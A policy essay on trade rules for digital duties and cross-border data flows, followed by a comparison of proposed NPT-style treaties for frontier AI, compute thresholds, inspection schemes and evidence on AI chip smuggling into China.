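At the WTO's 14th Ministerial Conference, the United States sought a permanent moratorium on customs duties on electronic transmissions that explicitly covered their content. India and South Africa had wanted the moratorium to end. Both sides compromised, and the United States eventually offered to extend it until the end of 2030, but Brazil and Turkey would accept only the usual two years. USTR's *Press Release Regarding the WTO's 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026) blames the two for blocking a deal that the other 164 members had accepted.

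In *MC14 Collapses as U.S. Strategy Derails Yaoundé Negotiations*, Goh (2026) blames the United States for tying other issues to the moratorium. Goh writes for Third World Network, an advocacy group critical of rich countries' trade policies, and relies partly on anonymous delegates. By this account, Brazil objected that a longer term would break with past practice, that "electronic transmissions" still had no agreed definition, and that developing countries would lose room to make their own digital policies. India, Colombia and Bangladesh wanted to link any extension to a separate moratorium, also not renewed, on intellectual-property complaints against members that had broken no rule.

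The disagreement also held up a plan for reforming the WTO. IISD's *World Trade Organization 14th Ministerial Conference Outcomes* explains that ministers had agreed on the plan's direction, but its formal adoption depended on a deal on digital duties.

Turkey dropped its objection in May, leaving Brazil as the only open opponent of a longer extension. According to Kanth, Brazil still wanted a two-year extension in September, while the United States wanted four years. Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* reports that the General Council, which acts for ministers between conferences, met in October without reaching a decision.

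The United States and its partners, a group of 19 members, have separately promised not to charge duties on one another's transmissions from 8 May, Nation Thailand reported. By September the group had grown to 25, counting the European Union as one. Their statement explicitly covers the content transmitted as well as the signal. China, India and Brazil have not joined.

### An e-commerce agreement without free data flows

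A more ambitious negotiation had begun in December 2017, when 71 WTO members agreed to start work on wider rules for digital trade. The number of participants later grew to 92. In July 2024 Australia, Japan and Singapore, which led the talks, published the text of an Agreement on Electronic Commerce in the WTO's *Joint Statement Initiative on Electronic Commerce* (2024).

Most of the text concerns the practical side of buying and selling online. Governments may not normally refuse to recognise a contract or signature just because it is electronic. They must protect consumers from online fraud, have laws on personal data and limit spam. The agreement permanently bans customs duties on electronic transmissions between parties. Many other provisions only require governments to "endeavour" to do something.

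The agreement contains no duty to let data cross borders and no ban on data localisation. The United States had proposed both in 2019, along with limits on source-code demands, but withdrew all three proposals in October 2023. USTR (2023) explained that many countries were still examining their approaches to data and needed room for those debates. *US drops digital trade demands at WTO* (Lawder, 2023) reports that the Biden administration wanted to leave Congress free to regulate large technology companies. The withdrawal angered business groups and some lawmakers. CSIS's *USTR Upends U.S. Negotiating Position on Cross-Border Data Flows* notes that both houses of Congress had approved the old objectives by large majorities.

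A data-flow rule was already unlikely before the American reversal removed its most powerful supporter. China, which was in the talks, reviews many data exports for security, and the European Union would not accept a trade rule that could override its privacy law. Leaving data flows out probably made it easier for both to accept the same text. The participants said they would discuss the missing issues in future negotiations.

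The agreement does mention data transfers in an exception for privacy. In the March 2024 draft, a government may restrict transfers to protect personal data as long as its law provides some way to transfer data under generally applicable conditions. Unlike the GATS exceptions, this one has no necessity test. CCIA, a technology industry association, objects in *Implications of the Privacy Exception in the WTO Agreement on Electronic Commerce* (2024) that governments could restrict data by invoking privacy. Article 3 reduces this risk by preserving existing GATS rights even when a government uses the exception, so a country that has opened its data-processing market could still face a GATS complaint.

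The United States, Brazil, Indonesia, Turkey and five other participants did not endorse the 2024 text of the WTO Agreement on E-Commerce. Adding it to the WTO's rules requires consensus, which India and others have blocked. In Yaoundé, 66 members that account for about 70 percent of world trade therefore adopted interim arrangements to bring it into force among themselves, according to the Australian foreign ministry's *Adoption of the WTO Agreement on E-Commerce with interim arrangements* (2026). The figure is 67 in later counts.

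None of them is bound yet. The agreement takes effect once 45 members have formally accepted it, and then only for those that have. A footnote in the June 2024 draft counts acceptance by the European Union as 27, one for each member state, so 18 more would be needed. Participants are aiming for the agreement to take effect by mid-2027, according to Omnitrans' *WTO members are working to bring an E-Commerce agreement into force* (2026). The Swiss government is consulting on the agreement until 28 January 2027.

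Other members dispute whether the group may use the WTO's staff and name. The Director-General, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, agreed to receive the formal acceptances, and India and Pakistan asked what authority she had to do so. The United States and Brazil joined the criticism in July, according to Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026). Pakistan stressed that it did not object to the agreement's substance. The European Union defended Okonjo-Iweala in October, according to Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026).

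### What the Pacific agreement requires

Regional trade agreements go further, and the best-known data clause is Article 14.11 of the CPTPP. *Uploading CPTPP and USMCA Provisions to the WTO’s Digital Trade Negotiations* traces the agreement to the Trans-Pacific Partnership, which the United States abandoned in January 2017. The other eleven countries signed the CPTPP in March 2018.

The article recognises that each country may have its own rules on transferring information, but it requires every party to allow cross-border transfers, including of personal information, when they are part of the business of a company or investor from a CPTPP country. This duty does not protect banks and other financial institutions, and the chapter mostly excludes data that governments hold.

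A government may still restrict transfers to achieve a "legitimate public policy objective", a term the article does not define. The restriction must not be a means of arbitrary or unjustifiable discrimination or a disguised restriction on trade, and it must not limit transfers more than the objective requires.

Suppose a country orders private hospitals to keep patient records in the country to protect privacy. If it lets local cloud companies store backup copies abroad but forbids foreign companies to do the same, the order probably fails the first condition. If hospitals could protect the records just as well by encrypting them and keeping the keys in the country, the order probably fails the second. Neither condition has established case law, so companies and governments have to guess how strict a panel would be.

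China belongs to a different regional agreement, RCEP. Burri, a trade-law scholar, identifies it as the first agreement with digital trade provisions to include China. RCEP also requires governments to allow data transfers for business, but each government decides for itself whether a public-policy restriction is necessary. Other parties cannot dispute a restriction that a government considers essential to its security. These exceptions make the duty easy for governments to accept but leave companies with little protection.

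### Approving countries, companies or laws

The European Union allows personal data to leave only if it remains protected. The European Commission can issue an *adequacy decision* after examining a country's privacy law, its intelligence agencies' access to data and the remedies available to Europeans. If the protection is "essentially equivalent" to the EU's, companies can send data there without further authorisation. Otherwise they usually rely on standard contracts and must check that the destination's laws allow the recipient to honour them.

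The EU's top court struck down data-transfer arrangements with the United States in 2015 and 2020, largely because of American surveillance. A third arrangement has applied since 2023, and a lower EU court rejected a challenge to it in September 2025.

The Global Cross-Border Privacy Rules (CBPR) system certifies companies instead of countries. Its members include the United States, Japan, Canada, South Korea and Singapore. An approved assessor checks a company's privacy practices against common standards, and the company can show the certificate to foreign customers and regulators. But a certificate does not stop the company's own government from demanding the data, which was the main problem in the European court cases.

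The Council of Europe's 1981 data protection convention, known as Convention 108, has 55 parties, including several in Africa and Latin America. Each party must write the convention's privacy principles into its laws, and in return other parties generally may not block data transfers to it on privacy grounds alone. A 2018 update allows for the EU's stricter rules, but by 2025 it still lacked the ratifications needed to take effect.

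### American and Chinese limits on data exports

The United States now restricts some of the transfers it once wanted trade rules to protect. Since April 2025 a Justice Department rule has barred the sale of sensitive data in bulk to China, Russia, Iran and a few other countries, or to companies tied to them. The rule applies to the genomes of more than 100 Americans, the precise locations of more than 1,000 devices, and the health or financial records of more than 10,000 people. An American company may still hire a Chinese one to process health records in bulk, but only under strict security requirements.

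China's controls apply to every foreign destination. A company needs a government security assessment to export sensitive personal information on 10,000 or more people in a year, or ordinary personal information on more than a million. It also needs one to export any "important data", a loosely defined category covering data whose leak could harm national security or the economy. Smaller exports may require a standard contract or a certificate. In 2024 China exempted many routine transfers, such as those for hotel bookings.

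Results for the same transfer differ widely. Suppose a heart monitor maker wants to send recordings from 20,000 patients to a foreign company whose AI will look for signs of disease.

| Route | Main rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Australia to Japan | CPTPP | Australia must allow it, unless a restriction meets the two conditions |
| France to Japan | EU adequacy decision | No further authorisation for the transfer |
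| France to Kenya | No adequacy decision | Usually needs a standard contract and a check of Kenyan law |
| Japan to the United States | CBPR certificate | The certificate can replace the patients' consent to the transfer |
| Senegal to Morocco | Convention 108 | Senegal may not block it on privacy grounds alone if Morocco protects health data equally well |
| United States to China | Justice Department rule | Allowed under strict security requirements, but selling the recordings is forbidden |
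| China to the United States | Chinese export rules | Needs a government security assessment first |

The medical purpose and the patients' interest in privacy are the same on every route, but a company that operates in all these countries may need several legal procedures for one product. A large company can afford these more easily than a small one.

### Commerce, rights, security and development

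Exporters of digital services regard data transfers as part of ordinary trade. Localisation laws can force a company to build or rent a data centre in every market, which adds cost without necessarily making the data safer, since hackers can break into local servers too. The group behind the Agreement on Electronic Commerce cites WTO and OECD research estimating that the agreement could add $8.7 trillion to world GDP by 2040 if every WTO member joined. But the agreement does not oblige members to allow cross-border data flows, so the estimate is not evidence for such a rule.

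In the European Union, the protection of personal data is a fundamental right. EU courts do not weigh a breach against the profits from trade, and negotiators cannot give the right up for lower tariffs. Critics reply that the EU judges foreign surveillance more strictly than surveillance by its own members' intelligence agencies, and that poorer countries have to copy European law to get approval for data transfers. Both complaints have some merit, but they are reasons to make the assessment fairer, not to send personal data to places where anyone can misuse it.

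Security officials worry about what a rival could do with bulk data on soldiers' movements or on genomes, which also reveal something about people's relatives. But almost any large data set has some security value, so a government can cite security to protect local companies. Restricting exports of the data may also fail to keep it from a hostile intelligence agency, which may steal it or buy it through a third country.

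Many developing countries mostly buy digital services from abroad. Their governments fear that foreign companies will collect their citizens' data, build products from it and sell them back. Some cannot afford the subsidies that rich countries use, so they want duties or localisation rules that would give local companies time to grow. Jose sets out the opposing case that such duties raise costs for every business that uses digital services, and that only countries with large markets are likely to sustain protected companies. This makes the strategy more plausible for India or Brazil than for a small economy.

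### Would a different method have worked?

The WTO's consensus rule was an important cause of the moratorium's lapse. By the end, the main dispute was whether to extend it for two years or about four. These positions were close enough to reconcile, and under majority voting a longer extension would probably have passed. The United States shares responsibility with Brazil, since it could have preserved the moratorium by accepting two years.

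Participants in the talks on the Agreement on Electronic Commerce left out a duty to allow cross-border data transfers, even though they did not need every WTO member's approval and countries that disliked the result could stay out, as the United States did. The need for consensus therefore does not explain why there is no global rule. CPTPP countries did agree to such a duty, but they were a smaller group and gave themselves a broad exception.

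Most-favoured-nation treatment is also a poor fit for data. A tariff on bicycles can be the same for every country, but the risk of sending medical records abroad depends on who receives them and which government can demand access. EU adequacy decisions and the American rule both distinguish between destinations for that reason.

The development objections look easiest to settle through bargaining, because rich countries could offer money, technology or tax reforms in exchange for open data flows, much as they traded concessions in 1994. Privacy is harder but still negotiable where countries are willing to raise their standards. *WTO Law and Cross-Border Data Flows* proposes a WTO framework that would combine data-flow obligations with rules to build trust in the internet, which could bring the European and Pacific approaches closer together. Even under such a framework, the United States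 would not allow the sale of Americans' genomic data to Chinese companies, and China would not give up its security assessments.

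## What would a non-proliferation treaty for AI contain?

In mid-2023 the Pope, the UN Secretary-General and some companies, governments and academics called for an international AI agency modelled on the IAEA. Belfield (2024) acknowledges in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that nobody had a substantive proposal for one at the time. The idea remained popular. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), who reject it in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, mention that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, still held up the IAEA as a model in 2025.

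Later authors have filled in much of the detail, but they disagree about which AI activities to forbid, who should inspect them, and what a government would get for joining.

### Chips in return for inspection

Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, proposes two institutions that would work together as the IAEA and the NPT do. An International AI Agency would set standards and check compliance, and a Secure Chips Agreement would deny advanced chips to countries that did not meet the standards.

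The agency would build on national laws. These would require a company planning a training run above 10²⁶ FLOP to notify its government, and eventually to get its approval. The company would also have to protect the model weights from theft, report its large data centres and let outside experts test the model before release. The agency would turn these national rules into common standards and monitor whether companies and governments followed them. At first it might only check that companies had published the safety policies they had promised. Inspections of data centres would come last, since the IAEA took more than a decade to agree on a template for its inspection agreements.

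The agency would also promote AI. Belfield adapts the IAEA's mandate almost word for word, replacing atomic energy with frontier AI, and suggests that members get help with skills and computing infrastructure.

The Secure Chips Agreement applies the export rule in Article III of the NPT to chips. A country that wanted to import 50,000 advanced AI chips for a new data centre would first have to regulate large training runs, keep track of its chips and satisfy the agency that it met the standards. If it later stopped complying, members would refuse to sell it the next generation of chips. Chips go out of date within a few years, so stockpiling them would not protect the country for long.

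Only a few governments would have to agree, because the most important suppliers are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. These governments would start by giving each advanced chip an identity number and recording its owners in a registry. They would then introduce random audits, require security features in the chips, and finally ban exports to countries outside the scheme. Belfield estimates that the controls would affect roughly one in 400,000 of all chips.

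Belfield expects the agency to begin as a group of American allies without China, and accepts that critics would compare this to the NPT's division between nuclear and non-nuclear states. But a country could join the group by adopting the standards, whereas the NPT doesn't let non-nuclear states become nuclear ones. A more serious weakness is that the threat to withhold chips would be least effective against the United States, which has the most advanced AI industry and is one of the chip suppliers.

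*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024), named after Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech, proposes a similar coalition of the United States and its democratic allies. Members would regulate frontier AI at home and share its benefits with other countries. They would also use their control of the chip supply chain to stop non-members from undercutting the rules. The scheme relies more on each member's own regulators than on international inspectors.

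### Non-proliferation with rules for the leaders

*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery‑Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) uses the name "NPT+" for a non-proliferation regime combined with clear norms on how countries may use the technology. Governments would enforce it themselves. According to the paper, no other multilateral approach to a powerful military technology has a strong historical precedent.

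A non-proliferation treaty for AI has been compared with three alternatives. Governments or an international body could monitor and limit AI development in every country. A single international organisation could control the most advanced AI, as some people proposed for nuclear technology in the 1940s. Finally, one country or company could gain a large enough lead to dominate everyone else.

Emery-Xu and co-authors found no clear case of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. Intrusive inspections have also mostly applied to regional powers. NPT+ avoids both problems because it focuses on stopping the technology from spreading, but that focus means it would do little about a dangerous training run in a country that already leads in AI.

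An international monopoly would deal with that danger more directly and require less intrusive monitoring, but states would give up some sovereignty. Belfield's paper includes a partial version, in which the United States and its allies would carry out frontier training runs jointly with companies. Emery-Xu and co-authors conclude that it is too soon to say which approach is most feasible.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

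In 2023, Robert Trager and a different group of co-authors made the proposal closest to a trade regime. Their International AI Organization would certify jurisdictions by checking whether a country's laws and regulators met international standards for civilian AI. The country would then license and inspect its own companies. Belfield's agency, by contrast, would monitor companies and data centres, and might send its own inspectors.

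The scheme draws on the international bodies for aviation and shipping and on the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. The task force publishes lists of countries with weak controls, and banks elsewhere become warier of doing business with those countries.

For AI the penalty would be more direct. Certified countries would refuse imports from uncertified countries if AI was used in the supply chain, and could also refuse to sell those countries chips. For example, they would refuse cars from an uncertified country if the manufacturer had used AI to design the engines, even if the cars themselves contained no AI. The penalty would grow as more industries used AI, but so would the cost to consumers in the countries that imposed it.

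This uses market access as an incentive, as the WTO does, but it would breach the most-favoured-nation rule unless an exception applied. The penalty is also harsher than WTO retaliation, because the excluded country could lose far more trade than its breach cost other countries.

Certification would help with a country whose companies were careless and whose regulator was weak, but it would do little about a government that passed good laws for its companies while secretly training a dangerous model for its own military.

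### A ban that would also bind the United States and China

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) contains a much stricter draft. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes that superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone. The draft's preamble is modelled on the NPT's, but the draft forbids every party to develop superintelligence, whereas the NPT let five countries keep their nuclear weapons.

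The draft defines superintelligence as AI so capable that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody knows how much training would produce such a system, so the rules apply to much smaller projects. If someone exceeds the limits without permission, the other parties are to assume that they were trying to build superintelligence.

| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
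| Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Training a new model with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring, using only methods on an approved list |
| Training a new model with less than 10²² FLOP | Allowed without approval |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden |
| Owning a cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips | Allowed only in a monitored facility |

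These limits are low. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the maximum. Belfield's figure for GPT-4, released in 2023, is about 20 times the maximum. People could keep using existing models, but companies could not train new ones on the same scale. Scher and colleagues describe all the numbers as guesses that negotiators would need to revise.

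The limit on clusters is supposed to make a large secret training run impractically slow. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, perform roughly 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. At full speed they would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. But they would reach 10²² in about a week and 10²³ in about ten weeks, so an unmonitored cluster of legal size could break the two lower limits.

Under the draft, intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips using sales records, electricity consumption and whistleblowers, and the parties would track new chips from the factory. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips in monitored facilities. A related version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* adds powers over approved training runs. Under its Article IV, the agency could demand copies of a partly trained model and order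 a pause if it found worrying abilities. The agency would have to keep information about declared runs confidential unless it found a violation.

The draft also restricts research, which the NPT does not do. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. After five years at that rate, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP could produce a model that would take about 240 times as much computing today (3⁵ = 243), so the fixed limit would allow much more dangerous systems. Article VIII of the *If Anyone Builds It* draft therefore restricts research on better ways of making frontier models, training methods for ordinary consumer hardware, and advances in making AI chips. Inspectors would interview researchers to check compliance. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of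 people have the necessary skills.

An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, would run the agreement, which MIRI's *Summary* (2026) still presents as a deal between those two countries that others would join later. The Council would decide by consensus, including on whether to approve *challenge inspections*, which are special inspections of suspected violations. As written, this seems to give each country a veto over inspections of itself, like the veto in the UN Security Council. The draft partly makes up for this by protecting each country's right to gather its own evidence, including by satellite.

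Members could keep AI chips and use them under supervision, while non-members would be denied them. If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions and then take stronger measures to disrupt the project. Scher and colleagues accept that the agreement would mean giving up some useful AI and the American lead, and that the political will for it did not exist in 2025. They suggest starting with smaller steps, such as sharing information.

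### Narrower treaties and a new inspectorate

Other proposals would let frontier development continue under conditions. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, under which national AI safety institutes would oversee audits of the most advanced models and could pause development if the risks were too high.

The ICT4Peace foundation (2026) proposes binding rules only for extreme risks that cross borders: loss of control over frontier systems and the misuse of AI for biological, cyber or military harm. The rules would apply only to systems above a threshold based on both computing power and ability. Countries could cooperate voluntarily on matters such as testing methods and incident reports, and would keep full control over everything else, including data policy. The proposal is modelled on banking regulation after the 2008 financial crisis, when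 governments agreed on common standards for banks whose failure would threaten the whole financial system.

ICT4Peace also argues that few countries will accept binding rules unless they get access to advanced AI in return. This is close to the bargain in Article IV of the NPT and almost the opposite of the WTO's single package of 1994.

In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) argue that governments can limit the development and deployment of frontier AI in ways that others can verify and independently audit. The model builds on their case for mutual restraint by the United States and China, so it resembles arms control between rivals more than the allied coalitions of 2024.

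Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari of Uppsala University ask in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* what kind of inspectorate an AI treaty would need, but leave open what the treaty would forbid. They studied 99 verification mechanisms in 33 arms control agreements from 1959 to 2015. In agreements between two countries, the parties inspected each other in 95 percent of cases and used an international organisation's inspectors in 5 percent. Agreements among many countries used an international organisation's inspectors in 47 percent of cases.

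One proposal would create a new organisation rather than give the IAEA extra duties. The organisation would involve industry as the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) does. Its monitoring would be modelled on that of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization, which uses a network of 337 facilities to detect nuclear explosions. The AI network would collect data on electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing. Inspectors would visit the largest data centres routinely, and others when the data looked suspicious or a member requested an inspection.

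Andersson Sundén and co-authors want unusual computing activity to trigger a challenge inspection automatically, because governments have been reluctant to accuse countries with powerful allies. An automatic trigger would avoid the kind of political bargaining that delayed the IAEA Board's action on Iran. Inspectors would still need permission to enter the site, and someone would have to act on their findings.

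The historical data support the proposal only partly, because they show which inspectors negotiators chose but not which were best at catching violations. A new inspectorate would also have trouble recruiting. IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers working on frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

### The proposals compared

| Proposal | What it forbids or licenses | Who inspects | What members gain | Closest part of the NPT or WTO |
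|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belfield | Licenses training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP; bans chip exports to countries that do not comply | National regulators and an International AI Agency | Advanced chips and help with AI | NPT Article III, and the IAEA's double role |
| Emery‑Xu and colleagues: NPT+ | Limits the spread of powerful AI and sets norms for its use | Member governments | Fewer countries with dangerous AI | NPT Articles I and II |
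| O'Keefe: Chips for Peace | Regulates frontier AI and restricts non-members' access to chips | Mainly national regulators | A share of AI's benefits | NPT Articles III and IV |
| Trager and co-authors | Bans AI-related trade with uncertified countries | National regulators, which an international body certifies | Access to members' markets | WTO market access, but without most-favoured-nation treatment |
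| Scher and colleagues | Bans superintelligence, training above 10²⁴ FLOP and some research | An international technical body, plus American and Chinese intelligence | Supervised use of AI chips | NPT Articles II and III, extended to the leading powers |
| *International Agreements on AI Safety* | Licenses the most advanced models | AI safety institutes | Assurance that others' models face the same audits | NPT Article III |
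| ICT4Peace | Sets binding rules for extreme risks only | Not specified | Access to advanced AI | NPT Article IV |
| Martin and Kelly | Limits the development and deployment of frontier AI | Independent auditors | Evidence that a rival is also holding back | NPT Article III |
| Andersson Sundén and colleagues | Left open | A new inspectorate with a monitoring network | Findings that are harder to dismiss as political | NPT Article III, with the OPCW as the main model |

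Most of these proposals borrow more from the NPT's inspection and export rules than from its promise of disarmament. Only Trager and co-authors rely mainly on market access, and their proposal omits the WTO's limit on retaliation.

### Assumptions that events have overtaken

Belfield's plan depended on American policies that did not last. A 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Belfield also expected a network of national AI safety institutes to test the GPT-5 generation of models and gradually develop common standards that an international agency could adopt. Several newer generations have since appeared, and governments have not created the agency.

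The United States came closest to a chip agreement of this sort with its "AI diffusion rule" of January 2025, which divided countries into three groups with different access to advanced chips and model weights (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The Trump administration abandoned the rule that May, just before it was due to take effect. But the rule sorted countries mainly by their relations with the United States, whereas Belfield would sort them by how well they regulated AI.

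A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP looks too high to identify every model of concern. DeepSeek-R1 used about one twenty-fifth as much and was close to the frontier when it was released. Developers have since improved models by giving them more computing power while they answer questions, which a training threshold does not count. Belfield warned in 2024 that major improvements in algorithms would weaken the case for the whole scheme. The scheme also assumed a big jump in ability every year or two, but leading companies now release new models every few months, so inspectors would have far less time between releases.

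Leaving China out is harder to justify now. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. More recent proposals therefore tend to start with a deal between the two countries. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, doubts that China would accept a deal that left it permanently in second place.

The 2025 draft may also be out of date. It allows people to keep using existing models, but Scher and colleagues warned that once AI could do much of AI research, a treaty would have to control its use as well as its training. By the summer of 2026 this was a practical concern inside the companies. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes an open letter in which more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support international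 tools for controlling the pace of "automated AI development".

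## Is AI enough like nuclear technology for the comparison to hold?

Most of these proposals assume that export controls and inspections can work for AI because they worked, more or less, for uranium. Horowitz and Kahn think the two technologies differ too much for that. They argue that AI has too many uses, has no scarce ingredient like plutonium, and gains military value gradually rather than at a threshold. They would rather govern AI through bodies like the International Civil Aviation Organization or the US Food and Drug Administration, which set standards for things that many people are allowed to have.

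### A technology with many uses

Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and debates about it tend to turn to nuclear weapons. AI, by contrast, is spreading through almost every industry, and Horowitz and Kahn expect armed forces to use it mainly for tasks such as decision support. AI might help someone build a weapon of mass destruction, but so might a doctorate in physics, which governments don't regulate as they do weapons.

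Most of the treaty proposals would not restrict everyday uses of AI. Belfield would control only the most advanced AI chips, which make up less than 1 percent of high-end chips, and expects international rules to focus on five to ten companies. Ownership has since become more concentrated. *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of findings from the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that five American companies held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

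This answers only part of the objection. A limit on the largest systems would not affect a bank's fraud detector, but a frontier model is general-purpose too. The same model may write software, read medical scans and explain how to grow a virus. A country could give up bombs and keep its reactors, but giving up the next frontier model would also mean giving up any medical benefits it would have brought. The limit would also not prevent harm from smaller models. If freely available models are good enough for most businesses, criminals and armies, as Horowitz and Kahn suggest they may be, controlling the frontier would not affect most of the uses that matter.

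The objection also oversimplifies nuclear history. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, Röhrlich, who wrote a history of the IAEA, argues that nuclear technology did not come with a clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses, and that most proliferation crises were disputes about where that line was. India, for example, called its 1974 nuclear explosion peaceful. Governments settled the line through long political, legal and technical negotiations, and adopted the controls they could agree on rather than the most foolproof ones. Even the 20 percent threshold between low-enriched and highly enriched uranium is a convention, since the metal's properties don't change abruptly at that point.

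Governments don't need to find a natural boundary in AI before they can regulate it, but the nuclear negotiators did have something useful to measure. An inspector can find out whether uranium is 19 or 21 percent enriched, and that figure is a good indication of how much work remains before the uranium could be used in a bomb. The number of FLOP in a training run is a much less reliable guide to what a model can do.

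### Is there anything like plutonium?

A government cannot build a nuclear bomb without plutonium or highly enriched uranium, however good its physicists are. Horowitz and Kahn describe the non-proliferation regime as essentially an export cartel, which works only if outsiders cannot get the goods elsewhere. They accept that chips are the closest equivalent in AI but don't think chips are close enough.

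Belfield replies that the chip supply chain is more concentrated than the nuclear one. Each dual-use item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which Belfield co-wrote, adds that because chips are physical objects, governments can control them in ways that do not work for data or algorithms.

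The supply of AI chips is still concentrated in 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), the Taiwanese company TSMC makes the processors for the leading AI chips and joins them to high-bandwidth memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make this memory, and four American chip designers bought nearly all of it in the second half of 2025.

Belfield's comparison is a little too favourable to chips, though, because the figure of 6 to 59 manufacturers is for equipment such as machine tools, not for the plutonium or enriched uranium that a bomb requires.

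### How many chips reach China anyway?

A few factories make the chips, but many companies resell them. On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a US Senate committee that "regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled" with Nvidia chips inside (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). He insisted that Nvidia had obeyed the export rules and blamed a supply chain too complicated to track (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026). Two bills with bipartisan support would tighten the export controls.

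Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, about a third of China's AI compute and 3 percent of the world's. One method added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases to reach roughly 530,000. The other multiplied the number of sellers on China's grey market by the number of chips each probably sold, which gave roughly 700,000.

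The 90 percent range, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. The total would be about 375,000 if the known cases were 80 percent of it, and 3 million if they were 10 percent. Neither figure accounts for false allegations.

One disputed case makes up about two-fifths of the alleged total. Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rents out computing power, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia audited the company and could not find about 50,000 of them, more than a third, according to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026). If a nuclear plant were missing that share of its plutonium, it would cause an international crisis. Nvidia later said it had located substantially all of the chips, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. But Huang told the Senate that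 Megaspeed had seemed unwilling to let Nvidia look in all the boxes.

In trade statistics for 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with smuggling, though it doesn't identify the chips.

Unlike plutonium, advanced chips can be used remotely, so Chinese companies can also use them without importing them. Megaspeed rented servers in Southeast Asia to Alibaba and others. Such rentals are generally legal if neither the chips' owner nor its parent company is headquartered in China. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together make up almost half of China's AI compute.

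### Can China make its own?

In 2024 Belfield cited assessments that smuggling was small and that China was years, if not decades, from making its own advanced chips. The assessment of smuggling now looks wrong, but the one about chipmaking still looks about right. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to make 1.5 million of them in 2026, compared with 5.9 million for Nvidia. Because Huawei's chips are much weaker, their total computing power would be less than 4 percent of that of Nvidia's. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind until at least 2030.

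Huawei also depends on foreign parts. A teardown of its leading 2025 chip found processors from TSMC and memory from South Korea. If Huawei could use only Chinese memory, its output might stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Horowitz and Kahn may still be right that Chinese companies will catch up eventually, but if a treaty were signed soon, withholding chips would matter for some years.

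More efficient algorithms are a harder objection to dismiss. DeepSeek trained its R1 model under American chip restrictions, and Belfield concedes that better ways to train a model across scattered computers would also weaken chip controls. So far, efficiency has not reduced the demand for chips. The four American designers spent $52 billion on chip components in 2025, up from $22 billion in 2024. This spending is good evidence that companies need more chips to stay at the frontier, but not that a dangerous model will always need so many.

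Chips are scarce enough for a treaty to keep a country behind. Since 2022, about 72 percent of new AI compute has gone to the United States and 10 percent to China. But chips may not be scarce enough for a treaty to enforce a worldwide cap. At full speed, 100,000 H100s, less than a sixth of the estimated number of smuggled chips, would reach Belfield's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 12 days. The smuggled chips seem to be spread among many buyers, which makes such a run harder, but a determined government could gather them.

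### Does a little more AI bring only a little more power?

Even one outdated nuclear bomb changes how other countries treat its owner. Horowitz and Kahn argue that AI is more like aircraft carriers or electricity, where the advantage depends on how good the technology is, not just on having it.

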